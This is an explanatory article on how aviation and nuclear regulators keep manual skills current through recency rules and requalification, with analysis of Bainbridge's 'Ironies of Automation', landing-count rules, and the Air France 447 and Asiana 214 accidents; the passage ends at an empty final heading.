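# Recency and requalification rules for manual skills in aviation and nuclear operations

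## What recency and requalification rules are for

Recency and requalification rules legally require people who hold safety-critical licences to keep showing that they can do the work. An airline pilot must have made a set number of recent landings, a nuclear reactor operator must have worked a set number of recent shifts, and both must pass tests at fixed intervals for as long as they stay in the job. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes those for reactor operators.

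The rules build on certification, which is a formal finding, by a regulator or an authorised examiner, that a named person can do a defined task to a defined standard. A recency rule lets the certified person do the task only if they have done it a set number of times, or for a set time, within a recent period. Pilots usually call this "currency". Requalification is the repeated training and testing that a person must pass to keep the certificate. Regulators need these rules largely because machines usually do the work, so pilots and operators do not practise it by hand every day but must still take over when the machines fail.

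### Who does what in the cockpit and the control room

Three devices do most of the routine flying in an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a height or heading the crew has selected, or to follow a route the crew has loaded. The autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed or thrust. The flight director only calculates how far the nose should be up or down and how steeply the aircraft should bank, and shows this as a pair of bars, or a similar symbol, on the pilot's main screen. A pilot flying by hand with the flight director on only has to keep the aircraft's symbol on the bars. Manual flying in the strict sense means flying with all three off, so that the pilot has to read speed, height, heading and rate of descent from the instruments, work out the correction, make it, and set the power as well.

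Long-haul pilots can fly around 900 hours a year but spend very little of that time flying by hand, according to Arunas Miezanskas, head of training at BAA Training, in *Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021). Sunjoo Advani, a simulation specialist interviewed for the same article, said that pilots learn to fly by hand in light aircraft, which behave very differently from big jets. After that they seldom fly a large aircraft by hand except on takeoff and just before landing.

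The US regulation *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (eCFR) defines "controls" as the apparatus that directly affects a reactor's power level or its reactivity, meaning the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die down. A licensed reactor operator may work those controls, and a senior reactor operator may also direct other licensed operators. When the plant runs steadily, automatic systems control pressures and water levels while the crew monitors readings, responds to alarms, tests standby equipment, makes small adjustments and hands over to the next shift.

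A trip is a sudden reactor shutdown. The protection system or the crew triggers it, the control rods enter the core, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The crew's hardest work may start then, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first, and that heat must be removed. The operators check that the rods are in, the turbine has stopped, the plant still has electrical power and water is still cooling the core. Then they follow written emergency procedures to find out why the reactor tripped and whether anything has broken.

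eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* lists the events that US reactor crews must practise. They include large and small coolant leaks, loss of electrical power, loss of feedwater (the supply to the part of the plant that makes steam), control rods that are out of position or will not move, and the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity. They also include ordinary manoeuvres such as startups, shutdowns and power changes of 10 per cent or more with the rods in manual control. An operator at a plant that runs at steady power for months may get few chances to do even these on the real controls.

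### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, criticised this division of labour in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, plus the duty of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

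Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary control because something has already failed. Bainbridge argued that the operator therefore needs more skill than average but gets less chance to maintain it. In her process-plant example, an experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore handle the controls like a beginner, and will then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own actions.

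Knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does. People most easily recall what they use often, and they retain classroom teaching poorly without practice. Bainbridge also noticed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm does not have that time. Close monitoring cannot make up for this, because earlier vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

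Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time. In the paper, she wrote of concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A workforce can look able to take over from the automation as long as the people who once did the job by hand are still there. When they retire, the number of licences may not reflect the loss of skill.

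As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was "laughable", the employer must provide simulator practice. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process basically behaves, but operators need a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She ended with the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

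Recency rules and requalification programmes look much like these two remedies written into law, though they did not come from her paper. The landings rule for airline pilots, in eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, is dated 1978. Her paper helps explain why aviation and nuclear operations count different things. She proposed that a process should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised, so a pilot may need good manual skills at once. She thought only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that develop within seconds, and gave the pressurised water reactor as her example. The reactor crew acts mostly afterwards, largely by diagnosing the problem and following procedures.

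Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument with no measurements of its own, so it gives no rate at which skill fades. Its reputation rests on how well it has fitted later experience. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch places Bainbridge's work in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when operator error led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing people from such systems altogether. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand noticed failures better than people who monitored an automated one. That result supports her point about detecting failures, but the experiment did not address the loss of handling skill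 over months and years.

### Three questions about one licence

An employer checking a licence may want to know whether the licence holder could once do the task, whether they have done it lately, or whether they can do it today.

Certification establishes whether a person could do a task when tested. The NRC's first written examination and operating test, for example, determine whether the applicant "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely" (eCFR). The licence then lasts for six years, and without further rules that finding would become outdated. Recency rules address whether the person has done the task lately. The main question is whether they can do it today, which no record settles, though a recent test comes closest.

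Recent practice can overstate or understate a person's present ability. *Making the Proficiency Call*, from AOPA, the US association for private aircraft owners and pilots, distinguishes currency, which means compliance with the regulations, from proficiency, which "speaks to skills". AOPA warns elsewhere that being current in a task does not necessarily imply proficiency at it, and accidents in the critical phases of flight have continued among private pilots despite the recency rules. The opposite error gets less attention. A pilot with twenty years' experience who returns from four months' leave may still land well but not be allowed to carry passengers, so a count of current pilots would leave out someone who could do the job.

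The two industries use the word "requalification" differently. In the nuclear rules it means a continuous programme for every licensed operator, in cycles of at most two years. In an older text of the airline rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart N—Training Program*, it means training for crew members who have become unqualified by missing their recurrent training or a proficiency check (a periodic test of an airline pilot, usually in a simulator, against a published standard). The nuclear sense is wider and better suited to comparing the two industries.

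### Four ways to test it

Regulators have four kinds of rule at their disposal, and each measures something different.

Some recency rules count events. To fly in cloud or poor visibility, a US pilot must have performed and logged six instrument approaches (descents towards a runway by reference to instruments) in the previous six calendar months, along with some holding and course-tracking tasks (eCFR, *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*). The airline landings rule also counts events. An event count doesn't measure quality, so six ragged approaches count as much as six good ones. It may also leave out how the pilot did them. The paragraph of § 61.57 on takeoffs and landings requires the pilot to have been "sole manipulator of the flight controls", but the paragraph on instrument approaches doesn't include this wording.

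Reactor operators keep an active licence, which lets them work in the control room without supervision, by standing a minimum number of shifts in each calendar quarter. For a shift to count, the operator must hold a crew position that requires a licence and carry out its duties. The rule measures time spent in a responsible post but not what happened during those shifts, so an operator can meet the quota in a quarter when the plant never left full power.

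Every US pilot who acts as pilot in command must have had a flight review in roughly the last two years, with at least one hour of flight training and one hour of ground training (eCFR's *§ 61.56 Flight review* leaves the choice of manoeuvres to the instructor). Counting hours measures the instruction a pilot received but does not show whether the pilot learned from it. The minimum may also become the norm. FAA guidance tells instructors that the two hours are "a floor, not a ceiling" and that they should manage the expectations of pilots with rusty skills. According to Flying's *FAA Releases Updated Circular on Flight Reviews and IPCs*, the agency dropped the phrase "biennial flight review" after finding that many private pilots took it to mean that they needed training only every two years.

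**Examining.** An airline captain has to pass a proficiency check at least once every 12 calendar months, and a further check or an approved simulator course within six months, according to the 2019 wording reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*. Reactor operators take a written examination and an annual operating test. Unlike the other rules, examining measures performance against a standard. But it tests only what the examiner includes, and the result describes performance on one day, for which the candidate may have prepared.

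The regulations also show how much regulators trust each method, because they specify when one may replace another. For example, passing a test can replace hours of instruction. A private pilot who passes a proficiency check does not need a flight review, and an airline trainee who passes the flight check does not need to finish the programmed hours of flight training. However, according to the eCFR text, if 20 per cent of the checks at a training base over six months are unsuccessful, the airline loses the exemption for trainees there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

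Regulators are less consistent about whether a test can replace recent practice. A pilot whose instrument experience has been out of date for more than six months must pass an instrument proficiency check to become current again, and passing it is enough. A reactor operator who has missed the shift quota needs 40 supervised hours on shift before resuming, whatever their examination results. The NRC evidently believes that operators gain something from being in the control room that its tests do not measure. This may be the feel of the plant, which Bainbridge's manual operators arrived early to get.

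### The question for an organisation

The same problem now occurs outside cockpits and control rooms. Some people who work with large language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code, now read *Ironies of Automation*. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's point about lost practice to people who check and correct a model's output. A firm that has handed work to such a system and relies on its staff to step in is in roughly the same position as the process industries in 1983.

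Airlines and nuclear plants have records that help a manager judge who can still do the work manually. US plants, for instance, must keep each operator's requalification examinations, including the answers and operating test results, until the licence comes up for renewal. From such records, the manager can list who once qualified, who has done the work lately, and who has recently passed a test of it. The three lists will seldom be the same length. A firm without these records has only job titles and its own impressions, so it has little basis for judging how many of its people could do the work if it had to switch off the automation today.

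## The recent-landings rule for airline pilots

Under the US rule, 14 CFR 121.439, a person may serve as a required pilot on an airline flight only if they have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aeroplane within the preceding 90 days (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*, as of July 2026). The rule binds the airline as well as the pilot. Landings in a Boeing 737 do not count towards the requirement for a Boeing 787, although the FAA can relax the requirement for an airline that operates closely related types.

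### How a scheduler applies it

The scheduler finds the earliest of the pilot's last three landings and counts 90 days forward. A hypothetical pilot who landed on 3 March, 20 April and 11 May is current until 1 June. If the pilot lands again on 20 May, the earliest of the last three landings becomes 20 April, and the limit moves to 19 July. The same calculation applies to takeoffs, though the pilot who flies a sector (one flight, from takeoff to landing) normally does both.

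As the limit approaches, the scheduler can assign the pilot to fly the next leg or book a simulator session. Under the US rule, the session must use a full flight simulator rated at least Level B, the second lowest of four grades. A qualified person must occupy each required crew position, and the crew must fly as if on a normal flight, without using the repositioning feature that puts the simulated aircraft straight back on the approach. A pilot who misses the limit must make supervised takeoffs and landings before returning to normal duty.

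Some pilots usually rely on a simulator to stay legal. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls restoring landing currency there "a routine chore for international relief pilots" and adds that airlines sent many domestic pilots to do the same during the pandemic. In *FCL.060 90 days restriction* (busav8r, 2020), a pilots' forum thread about the European rule, one pilot said their company was booking sessions only for the three takeoffs and landings, and that each pilot expected to spend a few minutes inside. Another poster put the time at seven or eight minutes with repositioning, which the US rule forbids. These claims are anonymous, but they suggest how little practice a simulator session can involve.

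### The European rule

The European rule, FCL.060, sets the same minimum of three in 90 days. In the EUR-Lex (2026) version, a captain or co-pilot must have carried out three takeoffs, approaches and landings "as a pilot flying", in the same type or class of aircraft or in a full flight simulator that represents it. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path while the other pilot monitors. A captain also needs one recent night landing unless they hold an instrument rating, as airline captains do. An airline may extend the 90 days to 120 if the pilot flies under the supervision of an instructor or examiner for that type.

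The words "as a pilot flying" are fairly new in the main clause. The text that busav8r quoted in 2020 lacked them, and pilots in the thread disagreed over whether a monitoring pilot could count the landing. A Dutch poster reported that the national authority had said they could. Another pilot objected that simulator checks in Europe can be up to nine months apart. Under the Dutch interpretation, a pilot could spend nearly all of that time watching a colleague land, then have to land in a 30-knot crosswind on a short, wet runway at night. The current wording does not let captains or co-pilots count landings they only monitored.

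Cruise relief co-pilots, who take over a pilot's seat so that others can rest, don't need any landings to qualify. They need three sectors as relief co-pilot in the previous 90 days, suitable training, or a proficiency check.

### The general US rules

US pilots outside the airlines, including private pilots, come under 14 CFR 61.57 (eCFR, *Recent flight experience*, as of August 2026). This rule also requires three takeoffs and three landings in 90 days, but only of the pilot in command, who must have been the sole manipulator of the controls. To carry people at night, the pilot must have made three night takeoffs and three night landings to a full stop. The airline rule does not distinguish between day and night.

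The pilot may fly the six approaches for the separate instrument requirement in real cloud, in clear weather with a device that blocks the view outside, or in a simulator. Section 61.57 exempts airline captains from this requirement on company flights if they comply with § 121.439 and with § 121.436, the airline rule on pilot certificates and experience. A captain who flies a light aircraft privately at the weekend must still meet the general rule for those flights. The exemption makes some sense, because every airline landing follows an approach and airline pilots take regular proficiency checks. But an airline pilot may have followed the flight director on all of those approaches, or let the autopilot fly most of each one.

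Canada's airline rule is even looser. Under Justice Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (1996), a pilot can meet the recent-experience condition either with three takeoffs and landings at the controls plus one sector on duty, or with five sectors on duty and no landings at the controls.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must have done | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines, § 121.439 | Every required pilot | 3 takeoffs and 3 landings in type | 90 days |
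| US general, § 61.57 | Pilot in command | 3 takeoffs and 3 landings as sole manipulator; the same again at night to carry people at night | 90 days |
| US general, § 61.57, instrument flying | Pilot in command | 6 instrument approaches, plus holding and course-tracking | 6 calendar months |
| Europe, FCL.060 | Captain and co-pilot | 3 takeoffs, approaches and landings as pilot flying | 90 days, or up to 120 under supervision |
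| Europe, FCL.060 | Cruise relief co-pilot | 3 sectors in that role, or training, or a check | 90 days |
| Canada, § 705.106 | Captain, co-pilot and cruise relief pilot | 3 takeoffs and 3 landings plus 1 sector, or 5 sectors, or training | 90 days |

### Whether an automatic landing counts

None of these rules mentions autoland, in which the autopilot flies the aircraft onto the runway. Airlines use it mainly in fog, but CASA's *Conduct of practice autoland operations* (2024), a circular from the Australian regulator, lists other reasons: crews must meet a separate recency requirement for autoland, airlines need to check that the equipment works, and an automatic landing can spare a tired crew a manual one. A pilot with only three landings in a quarter may therefore make one of them by autoland.

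The FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51*, a letter from its Office of the Chief Counsel to Daniel Murphy, states that a pilot using the autopilot is still "manipulating the controls" for the purpose of logging flight time. The office considers managing the autopilot equivalent to manipulating the controls. AOPA's *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged* dates the letter to March 2015 and infers that approaches flown on autopilot count towards the six required for instrument recency. But the letter interprets the logbook rule, § 61.51, and does not mention recent landings. In a separate interpretation of § 61.57, the FAA held that an instructor may not count a landing that a student flew. That ruling concerns which person had the controls, so it does not settle whether a pilot may count a landing flown by the autopilot.

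The airline rule is more open to interpretation. It requires a pilot to have "made" the landings, whereas the rule for charter and commuter captains, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, specifies landings made "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". The FAA could add those words to § 121.439, but they might not exclude autolands, since by the reasoning in the Murphy letter a pilot who manages the autopilot is manipulating the controls. To count only hand-flown landings, a regulator would have to specify that the autopilot must be off.

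In Europe, the term "pilot flying" excludes the monitoring pilot but leaves open whether the pilot flying may let the autopilot land. Posters on the pilots' forum debated this under the older wording in the thread *90 day currency* (memories of px, 2019). One argued that a pilot who monitors the autopilot all the way to touchdown has done everything the job requires and so has "carried out" the landing. Another thought it absurd, at least for a single-pilot aircraft, to read the phrase as anything other than flying the landing oneself.

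The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidelines for handling exemptions to flight crew recent experience requirements* (2020), which cover pandemic exemptions, are the closest thing to an official European view on whether automatic landings count. They describe flying skills as retained "by operating at the flight controls" during takeoffs, approaches and landings. That suggests hand-flying, but it isn't a ruling on automatic landings. Anyone who audits an airline's figures should therefore ask whether they include automatic landings and on whose written authority.

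### Nine minutes in a quarter

In a hypothetical example, a long-haul pilot makes 12 flights of 12 hours each in 90 days, each with a crew of four who share the landings equally. The pilot gets three landings, just enough to comply. If each landing involves about three minutes of hand-flying, that makes nine minutes in the quarter, or about 0.1 per cent of the pilot's 144 hours in the air. Takeoffs would add a few more minutes. If one of the landings was automatic and the airline counts it, the pilot still complies with six minutes of hand-flying from landings.

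The crew has to share the landings deliberately for each pilot to reach the required three. If they drew lots before each flight, a pilot on this schedule would end the quarter with two landings or fewer about 39 per cent of the time. Even with equal sharing, missing one return trip would reduce the pilot's share to two and a half landings.

A short-haul pilot who works 40 days in the same quarter, flies four legs a day and splits the landings evenly with one colleague makes 80 landings. At three minutes each, that is four hours of hand-flying. The scheduler's system shows both pilots as current, though the short-haul pilot has had more than 25 times as much practice as the other.

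The same 12 long-haul flights would give different results under European and Canadian rules. On a European crew with two cruise relief co-pilots, the captain and co-pilot would make six landings each and the relief pilots none, and all four would be current. A Canadian pilot would meet the recent-experience condition after the fifth flight without having landed.

Even the short-haul pilot's four hours may contain little manual flying in the strict sense. The landings rule doesn't require anyone to switch off the flight director or the autothrottle, so a pilot can follow the steering bars on every approach and still be current. It doesn't require any hand-flying at cruise altitude either, so a pilot could satisfy it for years without touching the controls there. The air is thin at that altitude and the aircraft responds differently. According to Werfelman (2017), in *Maintaining Manual Skills*,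 the FAA includes the difference between high-altitude and low-altitude performance among the things pilots must understand to fly manually.

### Why regulators count landings

Neither § 121.439 nor FCL.060 gives a reason for counting landings, but the advantages are clear from how airlines use the rule. Counting takes little work, because every flight ends in a landing and the crew already records who flew it. A landing is also hard to dispute once the rule defines which pilot gets credit for it, since it has a date, a place and usually a second pilot as a witness. Schedulers can see weeks ahead that a pilot will run short of landings, and can usually solve the problem by changing one roster.

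Counting minutes of manual flying would be harder than counting landings. An airline would have to work out from its flight data how long the autopilot was off, then decide whether to include the minutes when the flight director was on. A quota of minutes could also push crews to hand-fly when weather or traffic made it unwise, whereas a landings quota doesn't have this drawback because a pilot has to land the aircraft anyway. The FAA advises airlines against quotas of manual-flying hours unless they rest on scientific evidence.

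A simple count of landings proved useful during the pandemic, when flights stopped, simulators became hard to reach, and large numbers of European pilots missed the 90-day limit. The EASA guidelines let national authorities classify pilots using only the number and dates of their landings. A pilot who met the rule was "recent", one with two landings in the last 90 days or one in the last 30 was "partially recent", and anyone with less was "not recent". The authorities could let an airline pair a pilot who was short of landings with a more recent colleague or an instructor, for at most 180 days from the earliest of the pilot's last three landings. EASA also suggested restrictions on these flights, such as lower crosswind limits or a requirement for a working autoland system, which can land the aircraft automatically.

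Because the rule is a simple count, compliance is also easier to survey across the industry than flying skill. In *Survey 4 results* (2021), by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, 61 of 64 respondents reported full compliance with the worldwide standard of three takeoffs and landings in 90 days.

### The case against the count

The main objection to the rule is that schedulers can learn very little from a pass about how much practice a pilot has had. A 2024 safety advisory from the regional office of the ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, describes an experiment by Haslbeck and Hoermann that suggests the amount of practice matters. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a precision approach in a simulator on raw data, meaning from the basic instruments without the flight director. Pilots of single-aisle aircraft, who take off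 and land more often, made smaller errors than widebody pilots. Among the long-haul pilots, total flight time mattered less than daily practice once they had 2,000 or 3,000 hours. The rule treats single-aisle and widebody pilots alike. However, the two groups may differ in ways other than practice, and the experiment did not test whether three landings a quarter are enough.

The minimum of three landings also has little effect on pilots who land often, such as the short-haul pilot with 80. It mostly affects long-haul pilots, and because an airline has no legal reason to give them a fourth landing, the minimum can easily become the target. Pilots who fall short can make up the missing landings in a brief simulator session, which adds little practice. The proficiency checks cover more of the skill but are months apart.

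An airline could address part of this problem while still counting landings. If pilots also logged the height at which they disconnected the autopilot and whether the flight director was on, each landing would still have a date and a witness, and the scheduler could still plan for it. The airline could then distinguish a quarter with three automatic landings from one with three landings flown by hand on raw data, a distinction § 121.439 does not require.

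## Accidents and the advice to fly by hand

Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, and Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. Both aircraft could still fly when their crews lost control of speed and height. Investigators of both accidents recommended that pilots practise manual flying more, though they also blamed the cockpit systems and how the crews monitored them. Regulators in the United States and Europe have since urged airlines to let pilots hand-fly more, but have set no minimum amount for passenger flights.

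### Air France 447

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Two co-pilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the computers received inconsistent speeds. The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

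The false speed readings that started the sequence lasted about a minute at most. In the reserve mode the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any nose-up or nose-down input, and the pilot flying needed only moderate movements to keep the wings level. Instead he made large roll inputs and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowed so much that within a minute it could no longer hold its height. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. To recover, the pilot flying had to push the nose down, but he mostly held it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died.

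Both co-pilots held the necessary licences and ratings, and their training met the regulations. But neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for a different aircraft, the A320. Those sessions took place at a simulated altitude of about 10,000 feet, and the pilots knew the stall warning was coming. In normal cruise at high altitude, the wing is already much closer to the angle of attack that triggers the warning. Counting the pilots' recent landings could not have revealed this gap in their training.

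An internal Air France review found that long-haul pilots, and pilots who had trained from scratch for an airline career, sometimes flew poorly. The French aviation authority's flight inspectors had raised no specific concerns. They made about 80 inspections a year at an airline with 350,000 flights, and the BEA noted that crews know what inspectors expect and generally manage to provide it.

The BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in flying the approach to a stall and the recovery by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked for simulator sessions that surprise the crew, and asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the airflow, which pilots could not see directly.

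Those last two requests reflect the BEA's view that much of the accident was due to things other than handling skill. The crew got no message that the airspeeds disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, and may have drowned out other sounds. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. At least twice, the pilot pushed the nose down and the warning came back, then he pulled up and it stopped.

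The flight director may have misled him too. Its bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought he probably followed them, but this rests on a reconstruction because the flight recorder had not stored the bars' position. In earlier incidents, other crews had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, and the BEA concluded that other pilots might also fail to react to the first warning, as this crew did. Weak handling by two pilots does not easily explain this pattern, which suggests a problem in the training and design that all these crews shared.

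Still, the error in manual flying came early and made the others harder to correct. The safety procedures relied on the crew first controlling the aircraft's path and then diagnosing the fault. The BEA concluded that losing control of the path on this flight also prevented the crew from understanding what had happened. This closely matches Bainbridge's worry about an operator who cannot tell the fault from the effects of their own actions.

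### Asiana 214

*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013 with 291 passengers on board. The automation did not fail. The pilot flying was experienced and was training as a captain on the 777. His instructor, an experienced 777 captain, was making his first flight in that role.

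About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

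At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the approach at that point. They became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, too late for it to respond. The tail broke off against the seawall, and three passengers died.

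The manual task here was simply to watch the speed and add power as it fell. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB judged that the pilot would most likely have done so with more chances to fly the 777 by hand in training. Asiana's policy called for the fullest use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides, the airline's pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. At a normal rate of descent, that leaves less than a minute and a half of hand-flying before each touchdown, though every such landing would count towards a recent-landings minimum.

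In *Safety Recommendation A-14-52 through -55* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to change its policy to provide more manual flying, both in training and on scheduled flights. The airline had already said it would add simulator hours for landings without automated guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014).

However, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away, not a lack of manual practice. The contributing factors included fatigue, weak supervision, inadequate training in visual approaches, and a complex autothrottle, poorly explained by Boeing and Asiana, which made mode errors more likely. Asiana pilots also had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off for a visual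 approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots.

Asiana put more of the blame on the design. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed in HOLD. US and European regulators had warned Boeing about this feature. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, made a similar point to Asiana's. According to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), he thought designers who tried to make up for human unreliability had unwittingly created opportunities for new and sometimes worse errors.

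A pilot could therefore have prevented the crash by understanding the autothrottle, by watching the speed, or by controlling the thrust by hand. The NTSB argued that manual practice would also have improved the pilot's monitoring, because a pilot who sets the power has to keep looking at the speed. That is plausible, but the investigation could not test it. Seven of the 15 recommendations in the NTSB's letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation A-14-37 through -51* (2014), concerned automation. They covered training on the 777's autothrottle, a review of its design and better warnings of low speed near the ground. The NTSB did not ask the FAA in this letter to require hand-flying.

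### What regulators have asked for since 2013

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002) came out in 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. A SAFO, or Safety Alert for Operators, recommends action to airlines, which may choose an equally effective measure instead. The FAA cited evidence that manual handling errors had increased. It asked airlines to ensure that all pilots had chances to hand-fly, for example when workload was low, and noted that pilots on long flights with larger crews might get too few. It suggested hand-flying outside RVSM airspace, the layer above 29,000 feet where aircraft may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically and airlines must use the autopilot to keep that spacing. Pilots therefore have to use a simulator to practice at the height where Air France 447 stalled.

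In November 2013 the FAA made some manual flying compulsory, but only in training. The new rule added training in recovering from stalls, flying departures and arrivals by hand, and handling a loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France accident. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The US Transportation Department's own auditors thought this was not enough. For the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), they visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81 and interviewed managers, pilots and the FAA staff who oversaw them. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the two told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Because the sample was so small, the number of airlines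 that discouraged hand-flying could have been anywhere from a handful of the 81 to more than half.

Three years after SAFO 13002, the FAA did not know whether airline pilots were hand-flying more, a finding that doesn't depend on the size of the auditors' sample. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure, and only two of the nine airlines had analysed their own data on autopilot use. The FAA had also given its inspectors no guidance on how to judge whether pilots had enough opportunity to fly by hand. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots turn the autopilot on as soon as they can during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake that would count against them.

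The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards to determine whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain and demonstrate their manual skills. The FAA agreed, but said its 2013 rule already dealt with the recommendation. The auditors left it open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be sufficient.

The FAA's next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), or SAFO 17007, was more specific. It drew on the work of ACT ARC, a committee of airline, pilot and training representatives that advises the FAA. Airlines should "permit and encourage" manual flying on the line, including, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the whole flight. They should let pilots fly with different combinations of the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle, including all three off. The captain should decide case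 by case, considering the weather, traffic, terrain, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA also told airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and hour quotas that lack scientific support.

In 2019 the FAA took the problem to ICAO, where the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago presented *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*. They argued that growing reliance on automation was probably reducing practice and might be eroding skill. According to the paper's Chinese edition, *改善驾驶员培训以解决对自动化的依赖* (2019), they asked ICAO to find out how widespread the dependency was, define the manual skills that airline pilots need, consider whether new global standards were needed, and check whether licensing requirements prepared people to work as co-pilots. These requests were addressed to ICAO and placed no duty on airlines.

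ICAO then added reducing automation dependency to its work programme (Pierobon, *Training Highlights from ICAO A40*). An ICAO-sponsored group has since concluded that training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*). The group's finding supports the countries' concern, but it does not oblige airlines to change their policies.

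The FAA's most extensive guidance is Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022). It covers manual flying, the management of automation, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's energy, meaning its combined speed and height. The FAA treats these as parts of a single task, which suits the Asiana accident better than a separate campaign for hand-flying. The circular, issued nearly ten years after SAFO 13002, repeats the 2017 advice on flying whole departures and arrivals by hand. A pilot who posted that passage on a forum added, "Turns out the FAA thinks pilots should hand fly" (bLizZuE, *AC 120-123*). The circular sets out recommended practices, and in a draft the FAA described them as an acceptable means for airlines but not the only one.

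EASA is more cautious. Its latest bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025, SIB 2013-05R1), updates one from 2013 and encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on the line. EASA noted that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flight in normal operations, but said that airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise on passenger flights. Airlines should describe those conditions in their manuals, use recorded flight data to see whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and adjust the policy accordingly. These recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA decided that the concern did not justify a safety directive, which would bind airlines.

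### Quotas or the captain's judgement

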